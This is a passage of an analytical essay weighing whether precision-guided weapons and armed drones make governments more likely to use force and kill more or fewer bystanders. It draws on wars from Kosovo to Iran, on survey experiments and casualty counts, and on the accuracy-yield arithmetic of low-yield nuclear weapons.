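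NATO's 1999 war against Yugoslavia is the most plausible case of a war that would not have happened without precision weapons. NATO wanted to stop Serbian forces from driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo, and Clinton said at the outset that he did not intend to send ground troops to fight. The National Interest and Air & Space Forces Magazine both say the campaign would probably not have happened without guided weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that the wars of 1991 and 1995 had convinced NATO's leaders that they could control the destruction. It also reports that after NATO bombed the Bosnian Serbs in 1995, the American negotiator Richard Holbrooke said diplomacy would have failed without the precision bombing.

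The course of the war supports the magazine's judgement, though a magazine for supporters of the air force has an obvious reason to credit air power. The bombing took 78 days, far longer than NATO had expected. NATO lost only two aircraft in combat and no crew, but by Acton's account the alliance was close to collapse by the end. If it had expected heavy losses, it probably would not have started the campaign.

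In Libya in 2011, the United Nations Security Council authorised force to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's army but ruled out an occupation, which left air power. Dropping unguided bombs around besieged towns would have been hard to defend as a way of protecting the people in them, and every munition in Hacker's count was guided. Precision was therefore probably necessary for the intervention. It was not sufficient, because the intervention also depended on political conditions. Gaddafi had few allies, and the Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone. NATO's European members also ran short of guided bombs during the campaign, so large stockpiles were not what led them to intervene.

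In the campaign against Islamic State, which began in 2014, guided bombs probably affected the form and length of the war more than the American decision to intervene. The group had captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, and the Iraqi army was collapsing, so an American president would have been under heavy pressure to act with whatever weapons he had. With guided bombs, the United States could bomb for years while Iraqi and Kurdish forces did most of the ground fighting.

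American opinion in 2014 shows how quickly the stakes can come to matter more than the choice of weapon. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) reproduces two polls. In June, 43% of Americans favoured attacking Islamic State with manned aircraft, and by September, 71% favoured air strikes in Iraq. The questions were worded differently, which may account for some of the gap. But the aircraft and bombs were the same in both months, and in between, Islamic State had released videos of its members beheading American journalists.

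Drone strikes outside declared wars are the other strong candidate for force that would not have been used without precision weapons. The first came in Yemen in November 2002, and hundreds followed in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. They often targeted individuals in countries with which the United States was not at war. No president could have carpet-bombed a Pakistani village to kill one man, and raids by troops were dangerous enough to be rare. The National Interest concedes that these campaigns might not have taken place without precision weapons.

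Demand for the weapon also mattered. Watts recounts that engineers had begun to arm the Predator drone before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the United States first fired missiles from it in combat afterwards. The long hunt for insurgents and terrorist leaders then drove much of the technology's development. Without those attacks, the government might have had no reason to kill particular people far away, and Predators might have carried only cameras for years.

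In June 2025 American bombers attacked Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant built inside a mountain. Bateman and Stern describe how guided bombs struck the same spots repeatedly, each digging deeper than the last. No conventional air raid could have reached the plant without such accuracy. But the American air force had owned this type of bomb for more than a decade, and earlier presidents had not attacked Fordow. By the time of the raid, Israel was at war with Iran and had crippled its air defences. At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger air war against Iran, again using types of weapon they had owned for years.

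In the spring of 2025 the United States also bombed Yemen's Houthi movement for about seven weeks over its attacks on shipping. Governments have used force to protect trade routes for centuries, so precision weapons probably affected how the United States used force more than whether it did. That September, American forces began to destroy boats that the government accused of carrying drugs. The Coast Guard had stopped and searched such boats for decades while guided missiles were readily available, so a change of policy explains the strikes much better than a change of weapon. When the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, it combined air strikes with a special forces raid, so it was willing to use force even when that put its troops at risk.

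### When leaders turned down the precise option

In early 2011 senior American officials debated whether and how to attack a house in Pakistan where intelligence suggested that Osama bin Laden was living. Some of President Barack Obama's advisers reportedly recommended dropping a guided weapon on it from an aircraft. The house was a fixed target, and this option carried little risk for American personnel, but Obama rejected it. By Acton's account, a main reason was that nobody could have reliably confirmed bin Laden's death. Without confirmation, Obama would have struggled to justify violating Pakistan's sovereignty, and the United States might have spent years searching for bin Laden after killing him, or believed he was dead when he had escaped.

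He sent special forces instead, although their capture by Pakistani troops could have been a disaster for relations with Pakistan and for his presidency. The case counts against the idea that leaders simply choose the weapon that endangers their own side least. It doesn't show that precision encourages restraint, because he used force anyway. In the decision rule, the value of success depended partly on being able to prove it. Acton points out that proving success tends to get harder as precision increases, because a weapon that destroys very little also leaves little evidence. In 1991, analysts looking at photographs of a successfully bombed bunker often saw only the hole where the bomb went in.

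More controllable weapons can also lead to tighter rules about individual strikes. Benitez and Pietrucha complain that once guided weapons had shown how few bystanders a strike could harm, politicians and generals began to demand that none be harmed. In Afghanistan in 2010, aircrew had to master three extra layers of directives and take monthly tests on them. In Iraq in 2014, a general had to watch live video of each target before approving the strike, and if no general was available, the strike did not go ahead. The two officers think such rules prolong wars. Their complaint is still evidence against a simple link between control and use, because they describe commanders who had more precise weapons than ever but turned down attacks their predecessors would have approved.

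The best-known count of limited operations comes from the political scientist Micah Zenko, who studied "discrete military operations", in which the United States used a small amount of force for a particular purpose without trying to hold territory. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary, *Discrete U.S. Military Operations Have Been Ineffective*, he found 36 such operations, which met just over half of their military objectives and less than 6% of their political ones. The low political success rate supports Cohen's argument that precision creates illusions. A leader who hears that a missile has a 90% chance of hitting a building may use that number for *p*, but the relevant *p* is the chance that hitting the building will change what the other government does.

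Zenko believes that limited force has become more common since the Cold War. His count can't show that precision is responsible, because it covers only 1991 to June 2009, and the United States had both guided weapons and no serious rival throughout that period. Zenko's *Between Threats and War* also lists operations that officials considered but did not carry out. Guided weapons were available for one of these, a strike in the summer of 2002 on a camp of the militant group Ansar al-Islam, near Khurmal in northern Iraq. Studies that include only the strikes that took place would miss such cases, and so would exaggerate how often having a precise weapon leads to its use.

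### American dominance as a rival explanation

Guided weapons became prominent just as the Soviet Union collapsed, so the American record alone can't separate the effect of precision from the effect of American military dominance. In 2013, Watts still described long-range precision strike as virtually an American monopoly, so for more than two decades there was hardly any other country to compare with the United States.

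Israel and Saudi Arabia provide some limited evidence, because both acquired guided bombs without becoming superpowers. Acton finds the same attraction to fighting from a distance in both. In 2006, after the Lebanese group Hezbollah captured two soldiers, Israel began with air strikes and sent in large ground forces only after the strikes had failed. In March 2015, Saudi Arabia began bombing the Houthis, who had overthrown Yemen's president. It seems to have hoped that the strikes would set off a tribal uprising, but none came. By May, foreign-trained Yemeni fighters were arriving, followed by Saudi and Emirati troops.

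These cases suggest that precision makes leaders more optimistic about air power even in countries that don't dominate the world. They are weaker evidence that either war depended on precision. Both governments were responding to a serious challenge on their borders and were much stronger in the air than their opponents, so each had a local version of American dominance. Saudi Arabia also had American help. Israel had long been willing to use imprecise weapons when it thought the stakes were high enough. In 1981, its pilots flew close to an Iraqi nuclear reactor and destroyed it with unguided bombs.

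Russia provides the sharpest contrast because it has repeatedly gone to war without relying on precision weapons. It bombed the Chechen capital, Grozny, into ruins in two wars, mostly with unguided weapons. In September 2015 it intervened in Syria, again using mainly unguided weapons, although that lack of precision might have kept a Western government out of the war. American aircraft had been dropping guided bombs in Syria for a year. The two countries had different aims there, but their aircraft were operating over the same territory against some of the same groups.

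The likely reason is that the Russian government did not expect serious consequences for killing bystanders. Precision reduces those consequences, which matters only to a leader who would otherwise have faced them. On this reading, guided weapons should have the largest effect on governments that face critical voters, courts and allies, in disputes that are not vital to them. Kosovo and Libya fit that description well, but Chechnya, which the Russian government regarded as a threat to the country's unity, does not fit it at all.

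Russia's later experience in Ukraine shows the other sense of use, more force within a war already under way. From 2023, a year into the war, Russian engineers fitted wings and satellite guidance to old Soviet bombs so that aircraft could release them from beyond the reach of most Ukrainian air defences. Russian pilots were soon dropping thousands a month. Guidance did not cause the war, but it let Russia bomb heavily near the front while losing far fewer aircraft.

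The evidence from these wars supports a limited version of Acton's claim. Precision probably lowered the threshold for some small or optional uses of force by casualty-averse governments, most clearly in Kosovo and in the drone campaigns. It had much less influence on whether governments fought over what they saw as major threats. American dominance was important in nearly all of the American cases, but it explains less well how the United States fought. A dominant country with only unguided bombs could have attacked Yugoslavia in 1999, but only by accepting many more deaths among Serbian civilians or its own pilots. America's allies had trouble accepting even the deaths that occurred.

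### Experiments on voters, officials and police

Experiments can vary the weapon while holding the crisis constant, which is impossible with historical cases. Most such experiments ask members of the public about drones. In an early one, described in Lawfare, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh gave 1,248 Americans each one of several invented news stories about an attack. Military casualties affected their support more than the mission's chance of success did, and an article about the results in The American Prospect concluded that drones could tempt presidents to use force. The respondents were volunteers recruited online, so they may not have been typical of Americans.

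Walsh and Schulzke later ran a more elaborate version on a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. Each person imagined being secretary of defence and made five choices, each between two proposed attacks. The attacks varied randomly in six respects, including the weapon, the chance of success, the likelihood of civilian casualties and the purpose. This gave the researchers 10,000 descriptions of attacks, which they could use to estimate how much each feature changed the probability that people would prefer an attack.

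Respondents in the experiment, both Democrats and Republicans, preferred drone strikes to attacks by ground troops. The difference was moderate, about as large as the effect of a high chance of success or a low risk to civilians. But there was no statistically significant difference between a drone and an aircraft with two people on board. This counts somewhat against the idea that drones are uniquely tempting, and it conflicts with the June 2014 poll, in which 56% favoured drone strikes on Islamic State and only 43% favoured strikes by manned aircraft. Respondents in the experiment may have thought that pilots were already fairly safe.

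The design also limits what we can conclude about war from the result. Participants were told that the United States could carry out only some of the attacks, and they had to pick one from each pair. Their choices therefore measure which attack people prefer, assuming the United States will use force. A preference for drones over troops could lead to more uses of force, or it could change only how force is used.

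In further experiments, Walsh and Schulzke described a single planned attack and asked how strongly people supported it, which is closer to a test of whether drones lower the threshold for using force. Support was again higher for drones than for ground troops, though the difference was fairly small. People expected fewer military casualties from a drone strike but no better chance of success and no fewer civilian deaths, so the safety of American personnel seems to explain the difference. Drones did not make people more willing to support missions that would probably fail. The purpose of an attack affected support about as much as the weapon did, and counterterrorism was the most popular purpose.

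Even that modest effect may be partly an artefact, because people who read that the government plans to use drones may infer something about the conflict itself, for example that the area is too dangerous for soldiers. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, tried to remove this problem in three new experiments by leading respondents to believe that the weather had determined whether the attack would use drones or troops. Support for the attack then did not differ between drones and troops. If this result is right, safe weapons do less to increase public support for war than many critics of drones assume, although leaders may still fear a backlash that would not happen.

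Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider argued in *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (2017) that the effect of unmanned weapons on a president's choices depends on how much political and military risk he is prepared to accept. The same drone may therefore appeal strongly to one president and hardly at all to another. Their argument helps explain Obama's decision on bin Laden, in which he accepted a great deal of military risk to be certain of the result. The study relies on historical cases, so it doesn't estimate how many additional strikes drones cause.

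Macdonald and Schneider also surveyed several hundred American specialists who direct air strikes from the ground. When friendly troops were in danger, these specialists tended to prefer aircraft with a pilot on board, because they trusted a person who shared some of the risk. This finding concerns the choice of weapon during a battle, and it suggests that people who depend on a weapon may trust it less when its operator is safe.

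For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg had teams of national security professionals play through the same crisis with either drones or crewed aircraft. Teams were more willing to risk drones than crewed aircraft. Teams that had a drone shot down tended to respond with restraint, while those that lost a crewed aircraft were more inclined to strike back. A weapon that is safer for its user can therefore raise the number of missions and lower the chance that any one of them leads to a larger fight. Few teams took part, so the games are better evidence of how officials reason than of how large either effect is.

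A real incident in June 2019 fits the pattern. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, President Donald Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then cancelled it, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found it much harder to say that if a crew had died. But the United States might also have kept a crewed aircraft further from Iran, where it would not have been shot down.

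The nearest thing to a randomised trial of a more controllable weapon comes from policing. Barak Ariel and colleagues (2019) tested Tasers, which fire electrified darts to incapacitate a person, with the City of London police. For a year, they randomly assigned shifts to include an officer with a Taser or not. Across nearly 6,000 incidents, officers used force 48% more often on the Taser shifts, and even officers without a Taser used more force when a colleague was carrying one. Assaults on officers appeared to double, although the numbers were very small.

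Officers used more force during the Taser trial, as people who worry about controllable weapons would predict, but they fired the Tasers only twice in the whole year. Almost all of the extra force consisted of other methods, such as handcuffs and physical restraint. The researchers thought that the sight of a weapon made people on both sides more aggressive. A guided bomb in a distant warehouse is unlikely to have that effect on a foreign government. The Taser also added a weapon where there had been none, because most London police don't carry guns. The trial is therefore good evidence that equipment can change how often people use force in general, but poor evidence about whether precision makes leaders bomb more.

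Historians and political scientists could get closer to an answer by comparing how countries behaved before and after they acquired guided bombs and armed drones. Many have acquired them since 2013, at different times and often because an exporter was willing to sell. If precision makes leaders more willing to use force, these countries should begin to use it in disputes they would previously have tolerated, and similar neighbours without the weapons should not. Researchers could also study shortages, since Hacker finds that the United States ran low on guided munitions in one campaign after another. If precision has this effect, governments that depend on it should be more reluctant to start optional wars when their stocks are nearly empty. Either test would need records of the operations that leaders considered and rejected, which governments usually keep secret for decades.

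## Whether fewer deaths per strike outweighed more strikes

A government that bombs more often because its bombs are precise may still kill fewer bystanders in total. If deaths per strike fall by a fraction *f*, the total stays the same when the number of strikes rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

If deaths per strike fall by 80%, as in the earlier invented example, total deaths stay the same when there are five times as many strikes. The break-even point is twice as many strikes after a 50% fall and twenty times as many after a 95% fall.

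A "strike" here means an attack on one target, however many bombs it takes. In *Precision Paradox and Myths of Precision Strike in Modern Armed Conflict*, Amos Fox cites Gulf War analysts who found that one tonne of guided bombs replaced 12 to 20 tonnes of unguided ones. If a tonne of guided bombs killed as many bystanders as a tonne of unguided ones, bystander deaths per target would fall by 92% to 95%, and commanders could attack at least 12 times as many targets before total bystander deaths rose.

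### Who counted the dead

For Yugoslavia in 1999, the most careful count is in Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Deaths in the NATO Air Campaign*. Its researchers confirmed 90 incidents in which NATO bombs killed civilians, inspected 42 of the sites, and put the dead at 488 to 527. The Yugoslav government publicly claimed 1,200 to 5,000, although its own detailed list contained only about 400, according to Amnesty International's *Collateral Damage or Unlawful Killings*. NATO published no estimate. Some of the disagreement was about who killed the victims. Yugoslav officials blamed NATO for 95 deaths at Dubrava prison in Kosovo, but Human Rights Watch found that bombs killed about 19 prisoners and that guards and security forces then executed at least 76.

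The counts for Mosul are much further apart. Iraqi forces retook the city from Islamic State between October 2016 and July 2017, with air and artillery support from an American-led coalition. Airwars, in *Death in the city* (2018), attributes 1,066 to 1,579 civilian deaths to the coalition and considers that range probably much too low. The Associated Press estimated, partly from mortuary records, that all sides together killed 9,000 to 11,000 civilians, at least a third of them in coalition or Iraqi attacks. Fox gives the Pentagon's range as 320 to 1,400.

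According to PAX and Airwars' *Through the Rubble* (2020), coalition fire probably killed at least 1,600 civilians in Raqqa, which coalition-backed Syrian fighters captured in October 2017. The coalition had admitted 25 deaths by the spring of 2018. Its count later reached 178, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022).

Official death counts are too low partly because most people killed in city bombing die indoors, where aircraft cameras can't see them. Airwars found that the coalition relied on strike video and almost never sent investigators, even after it controlled the area. United Nations investigators concluded that a coalition strike on a school near Raqqa in March 2017 had killed 150 civilians, but a year later the coalition still put the number at zero.

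| Campaign | Attackers' own count | Outside count of deaths from their fire | Munitions | Deaths per 100 munitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia, 1999 | none published | 488–527 (Human Rights Watch) | about 23,000 | about 2 |
| Mosul, 2016–17 | 320–1,400 | 1,066–1,579 (Airwars) | over 29,000 | 4–5 |
| Raqqa, 2017 | 178 | at least 1,600 (PAX and Airwars) | 20,000–30,000 or more | 5–8 |

The last column uses the outside counts, and Hacker's figures for the munitions in Yugoslavia. Only 29% of those munitions were guided, compared with roughly 95% of the bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft released over Iraq and Syria. Deaths per munition rose anyway, but this doesn't show that guidance made bombs deadlier, because much of the artillery fired into Raqqa was unguided and the places attacked were very different. At the end of May 1999 NATO dropped large numbers of unguided bombs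 on western and southern Kosovo, and Human Rights Watch found no resulting rise in civilian deaths, because most people had already left. In Belgrade, where NATO used only guided weapons, there were as many fatal incidents as in any other city.

The comparison is fairer within a single battle. Airwars obtained monthly munitions figures for Mosul and compared them with the deaths that local people blamed on the coalition. From March to June 2017, there were 21 to 24 alleged deaths per 100 munitions each month, while the monthly number of munitions varied between 3,400 and 5,500. The alleged death toll therefore rose and fell with the number of munitions used. In July the rate jumped to about 72, as the fighting closed in on the crowded Old City and it became harder to tell whose fire had killed people.

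### Drone strikes and the air war on Iran

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit, counted 57 covert air strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under President George W. Bush and 563 under Obama, most of them by drones. Obama's strikes killed between 384 and 807 civilians. Bush's would have had to kill an average of 7 to 14 civilians each to match that. That is unlikely, because the Bureau's figures for Obama's first five years, in Truthdig's *More Than 2,400 Killed in Obama’s Drone Wars*, average about six deaths per strike, including fighters. The tenfold rise in strikes therefore almost certainly outweighed any improvement in deaths per strike. But both presidents had precise weapons, so this comparison measures a change of policy rather than the effect of precision.

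The American government reported far fewer non-combatant deaths, 64 to 116 in 473 strikes between 2009 and 2015, while the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016) gives 380 to 801. The two sides nearly agreed on the minimum number of people killed, which the White House put at 2,436, but disagreed mostly about which of the dead were civilians.

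The same problem affects the counts from the 2026 war on Iran. NIAC's *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran* reports two of them. The Norway-based group Hengaw counted 7,650 dead, of whom 1,030 were civilians. The US-based group HRANA counted fewer than half as many dead (3,636) but more civilians (1,701).

American forces alone had hit more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, according to The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026). Even using NIAC's highest figure of 2,362 civilian deaths, fewer than one civilian died for every five of those targets, and counting Israel's targets would lower the rate further. The total was large because there were so many strikes. HRA and Airwars' *The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop* (2026) adds that speed can also raise the harm of each strike, since planners have less time to check each target.

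### When the bomb hits the wrong building

Bystanders die because a bomb misses, because someone chose the wrong aim point, or because they are inside or beside the right target. Guidance can prevent only the first kind of death, though smaller warheads can reduce the others. If misses caused 60% of the deaths, perfect guidance would cut deaths per strike by 60%, and two and a half times as many strikes would cancel the gain. In 1999 the Pentagon acknowledged about 30 incidents of unintended damage in Yugoslavia. In a third of them the weapon had hit its target but also killed civilians. Officials blamed technical failure for only two, although they had not yet explained many of the rest.

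Planners of the strike that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had the right address for their target but picked out the wrong building. The strike killed three Chinese journalists and set off violent protests at the American embassy in Beijing. Precision probably made this mistake worse, because an unguided bomb aimed at the embassy might have missed.

American forces seem to have repeated the error on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, when a strike destroyed a girls' school in Minab beside a Revolutionary Guard compound. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) cites two unnamed sources who said officials had used out-of-date intelligence. According to *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a wall separated the school from the base by 2016, but American target data still listed the school as military.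 Bloomberg reported at least 123 children killed, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), while the brief by HRA and Airwars gives a count of at least 168.

### Targets in cities

Precision can also make commanders willing to attack places they would once have avoided. On 23 April 1999, NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in central Belgrade, in one of the deadliest strikes of the Kosovo war. French and American officials had disagreed about whether it was a lawful target. The question would hardly have come up with unguided bombs, because attacking one office building would have endangered the whole neighbourhood.

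On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on a building in western Mosul to kill snipers on its roof. The crew used a delayed fuse to limit the damage, but at least 105 civilians died. Airwars suggests that precision may increase total harm by making armed forces overconfident about using explosives in crowded cities. If commanders in Mosul had trusted their weapons less, they might not have attacked an occupied building to kill a few snipers, or they might have shelled it instead.

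Policy mattered as well. In December 2016 the Obama administration let more junior personnel call in air strikes, and two journalists investigating deaths in eastern Mosul noticed a sharp increase within about two weeks. In Raqqa the United States relied heavily on air power and artillery so that it could keep few of its own troops on the ground. Guided weapons helped make that choice possible but didn't make it necessary. The Washington Examiner's *US and allies didn’t do enough to lessen civilian casualties* reports that a RAND Corporation study of the battle, done for the Pentagon, concluded that this approach reduced the danger to American forces but put civilians at greater risk.

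### The precision paradox

Fox, who helped to plan the campaign against Islamic State, argues that precise weapons can increase destruction even when they hit what they were aimed at. When an accurate strike fails to achieve its purpose, the attacker strikes again, and the damage builds up. He calls this the precision paradox. In March and April 2003, American forces tried to kill 13 senior Iraqi leaders from the air. All 13 survived, and more than 100 bystanders died.

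Mosul is his main example. Islamic State fighters dug tunnels between buildings, and when a bomb hit one building the survivors moved to another, which the coalition then had to find and bomb. An American army study group found that wrecking a building did not necessarily do comparable harm to the fighters inside. Coalition aircraft also carried out "morale strikes" on unimportant objects to encourage Iraqi troops who were reluctant to advance.

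This explains well how precise bombing can leave a city in ruins, but it is much weaker evidence that precision caused the deaths. Fighters can also escape unguided bombs through tunnels, and commanders would repeat those attacks too. Repetition alone would cancel an 80% fall in deaths per strike only if attackers had to return to each target five times as often as they would with unguided bombs, and Fox gives no reason to expect that.

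Much of the fire in Mosul was also unguided. Iraqi police launched crude rockets into the Old City, and Islamic State used artillery, human shields and more than 700 vehicle bombs. Fox accepts that there is too little public information to divide the blame, and that nobody can rerun the battle with unguided weapons. He also writes that precise and unguided campaigns do comparable damage. If so, precision didn't help the people of Mosul, but that doesn't show that it killed more of them. The bomb aimed at the rooftop snipers is better evidence that precision caused deaths, but nobody knows how many strikes were like it.

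### Comparisons with unguided bombing

In February 1945 British and American bombers killed about 25,000 people in Dresden in three days, more than twice the Associated Press estimate for all sides in nine months at Mosul. The difference is not all due to guidance, because the British aimed their attack at the city itself.

Russia's bombing in Syria is a closer comparison. Airwars estimated in 2018 that perhaps 5% of Russian munitions there were guided. Local monitors blamed Russia for at least 7,000 civilian deaths, with some estimates as high as 11,000, while Airwars attributed between about 6,250 and 9,600 to the coalition in Iraq and Syria together. Airwars concluded that bombing intensity and population density matter more than the type of weapon.

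Similar totals can come from very different rates, however. The coalition had been bombing for a year longer and had fought for two large cities. Nobody has a reliable count of Russian munitions, so we can't calculate deaths per Russian strike. Russia also reportedly bombed hospitals on purpose, and more accurate weapons would only have made such attacks more effective.

RAND's work on Raqqa offers some evidence that precision weapons, or at least the precautions taken with them, reduced civilian casualties. The battle left 60% to 80% of the city uninhabitable, but RAND found fewer civilian casualties than that much destruction would suggest. There were about three damaged structures for each casualty, according to CNN (2022). But many residents had fled before the worst of the fighting, which would have lowered casualties whatever weapons were used.

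### What people demand of an attacker with precise weapons

The laws of war require attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and a force with guided bombs and live video can feasibly do more. In the 1999 war, the stricter standard that Acton describes took hold within weeks. After NATO hit civilians on a train and in a refugee convoy in April, it told pilots not to attack military vehicles mixed in with civilian ones. The White House stopped American forces from using cluster bombs after some killed civilians in the city of Nis in May. After a midday attack on a bridge at Varvarin, commanders ruled out bombing bridges in daylight, at weekends, on market days or on holidays.

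Such rules reduce both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, so they work against the extra use that precision encourages. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of old intelligence at Minab as a failure to take all feasible precautions, a demand that would have made little sense to a bomber crew in 1943. But the rules depend on a government that cares about criticism. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed "stupid rules of engagement" during the same war, and HRA and Airwars report that the Pentagon has cut its resources for preventing civilian harm since 2025.

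### How many strikes would have happened anyway

The break-even calculation depends on how many strikes would have taken place without precise weapons, a number that casualty counts don't include. That number probably differs a great deal between campaigns. Iraq would almost certainly have fought to recover Mosul with whatever weapons it could get, so even a modest fall in deaths per strike probably saved lives there, unless precision led commanders to attack many more buildings.

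NATO would probably have stayed out of Kosovo if it had lacked guided weapons. If so, all of the roughly 500 deaths from its bombing were additional, however few people each strike killed. Whether the war was worth fighting then depends on how many Kosovo Albanians it saved, which the count of bombing deaths doesn't show.

Without drone strikes in Pakistan, there might have been no attacks, or the Pakistani army might have launched more offensives. One of its offensives in 2009 drove about two million people from their homes. Better estimates will be hard to get because, as Fox notes, most of the numerical data on precision strikes is secret or was never collected.

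## Whether smaller, more precise nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely

In nuclear planning, the main benefit of precision is that a smaller explosion can destroy the target, which kills fewer people nearby. Critics fear that this makes a president more willing to order a nuclear strike, and defenders hope that it makes adversaries less willing to provoke one. Both are talking about exploding a nuclear weapon in war, which nobody has done since 1945, although governments have deployed many small nuclear weapons.

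### How accuracy reduces the yield a target requires

The distance at which an explosion can crush a hardened target grows roughly with the cube root of its yield. The chance of landing within that distance depends on the distance divided by the CEP. Together these mean that a warhead's lethality against a hardened target varies roughly as

$$\frac{Y^{2/3}}{\mathrm{CEP}^2}$$

where *Y* is the yield. Two warheads with the same value have the same chance of destroying the target. If the CEP halves, the lethal distance can halve too, which takes only an eighth of the yield. The yield needed therefore varies as the cube of the CEP.

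The standard example is the B61-12, an American nuclear bomb with a steerable tail. Hans Kristensen reports in *General Confirms Enhanced Targeting Capabilities of B61-12 Nuclear Bomb* that older American nuclear bombs landed within 110 to 170 metres of their targets in test drops, and he estimates that half of the new bombs would land within about 30 metres. Going from 110 metres to 30 divides the yield needed by (110/30)³, or about 49, so a target that required 50 kilotons now requires about 1.

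Kristensen also reports that a 50-kiloton explosion at ground level leaves a crater with a radius of 30 metres in hard dry rock and 68 metres in wet soil. A small, well-built underground structure suffers severe damage if it lies within 1.25 crater radii of the explosion. If misses follow a bell curve and crater radius grows with the cube root of yield, these figures imply the following chances of severe damage from one bomb.

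| Yield | CEP | Hard dry rock | Wet soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kilotons | 110 metres | 8% | 34% |
| 50 kilotons | 30 metres | 66% | over 99% |
| 10 kilotons | 30 metres | 31% | 85% |
| 1 kiloton | 30 metres | 8% | 34% |

The 1-kiloton bomb is as likely to destroy the bunker as the old 50-kiloton one, but in hard rock the old one would have failed more than nine times in ten. A planner who wants to be confident of success has to use some of the extra accuracy to improve those odds, so the yield can't be reduced nearly as much. The factor of 49 is therefore an upper limit on how much smaller the explosion gets in practice.

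The formula is also limited to small, hard targets whose position the planner knows. An airfield or a scattered tank division covers a wide area, so even a perfectly aimed small explosion misses most of it. Destroying a very deep bunker takes a minimum yield however close the bomb lands, because the shock has to travel down to it. Accuracy may also be worse in wartime than in tests, since an enemy can jam guidance systems.

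Much of the danger to people far from the target comes from fallout, the radioactive debris that an explosion at or near the ground throws into the air. Kristensen uses the example of Fordow, the Iranian enrichment plant, where a B61-12 set to 10 kilotons would produce a far smaller fallout plume than a 360-kiloton bomb. The drop in yield fits the formula reasonably well, since dividing 360 by 49 gives a little over 7.

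The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that accuracy can nearly eliminate fallout. A nuclear explosion produces little fallout if it is high enough to keep its fireball off the ground, but the blast at ground level is then weaker, so the warhead has to burst almost directly over the target. They argue that guidance is now good enough for this, and that nuclear use no longer always means mass slaughter.

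*The Nukes We Need*, a 2009 essay in Foreign Affairs, modelled an American attack on the 20 silos that then held China's long-range missiles. In the model, high-yield warheads exploding at ground level killed three to four million people, while low-yield weapons killed fewer than 1,000. The estimates cover only deaths from the attack itself, not from any Chinese retaliation with surviving missiles.

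They are also out of date for China. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) cites an American assessment that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and estimates China's arsenal at about 620 warheads. Attacking a force of that size would take many more weapons, and much more could go wrong.

### Small nuclear weapons in the Cold War

Low-yield nuclear weapons existed long before anyone could make them precise. The Davy Crockett, a tiny weapon fired from a recoilless gun with a range of a few kilometres, entered service in 1961. Soldiers expected its radiation to cause most of the deaths. Wolfsthal (2017) recalls in *Say No to New, Smaller Nuclear Weapons* that the United States also had nuclear landmines and nuclear charges for divers to attach to ships' hulls.

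NATO wanted small nuclear weapons because it expected to be outnumbered in a war in Europe. But the damage from many small explosions adds up. In 1955, NATO's air forces practised a nuclear war in an exercise called Carte Blanche. Umpires counted 335 simulated nuclear explosions, most of them on West German soil, and estimated that about 1.7 million Germans would have died. The results caused a scandal in West Germany, one of the countries NATO was meant to defend.

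By the early 1970s, officials in Washington worried more about war plans than warheads. The American war plan offered the president several choices, but even the smallest was a massive attack. In January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242, ordering planners to prepare limited nuclear options, meaning strikes with a small number of weapons on selected targets. These options would give a president more control over the size and targets of an attack without requiring new warheads.

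Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the reasoning in a 1977 report to President Jimmy Carter. A study group had concluded that the threat of massive retaliation was believable only against the very largest attacks, and that the United States could no longer hope to save its cities by destroying Soviet missiles first. Controlling escalation was therefore the only way left to limit the damage. A limited strike was supposed to persuade Soviet leaders to stop by showing them that they could not win without heavy losses, while leaving them with enough still to lose.

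The report said it was perhaps impossible to know how far such strikes could influence Soviet behaviour, but justified trying anyway because the stakes were so high and nobody had a clearly better idea. Brzezinski was more sceptical in his covering memorandum to Carter, *Secretary Brown’s Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*. He thought the procedure for a limited nuclear war was unrealistic, partly because the Soviet Union said it preferred to attack command centres at the beginning of a conflict. Such attacks could cut off a leader's communications, making it hard to negotiate when to stop.

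The neutron bomb brought the argument to the public. It was a small warhead, of about a kiloton, that released more of its energy as radiation and less as blast, and it was designed to kill Soviet tank crews in West Germany without flattening nearby towns. After The Washington Post revealed the project in 1977, opponents called it the ideal capitalist weapon because it killed people and spared property. They also argued that a weapon designed to do less damage to an ally's towns would be easier to use there. Carter postponed production in April 1978. President Ronald Reagan had the warheads built in the 1980s but kept them in the United States, and his successor's government retired them.

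The protests against the neutron bomb count somewhat against the idea that smaller effects make nuclear weapons acceptable. The bomb became notorious because of its reduced blast. Thousands of dirtier American warheads were already in Europe, and far fewer people had marched against those.

### From a ban on small warheads to the W76-2

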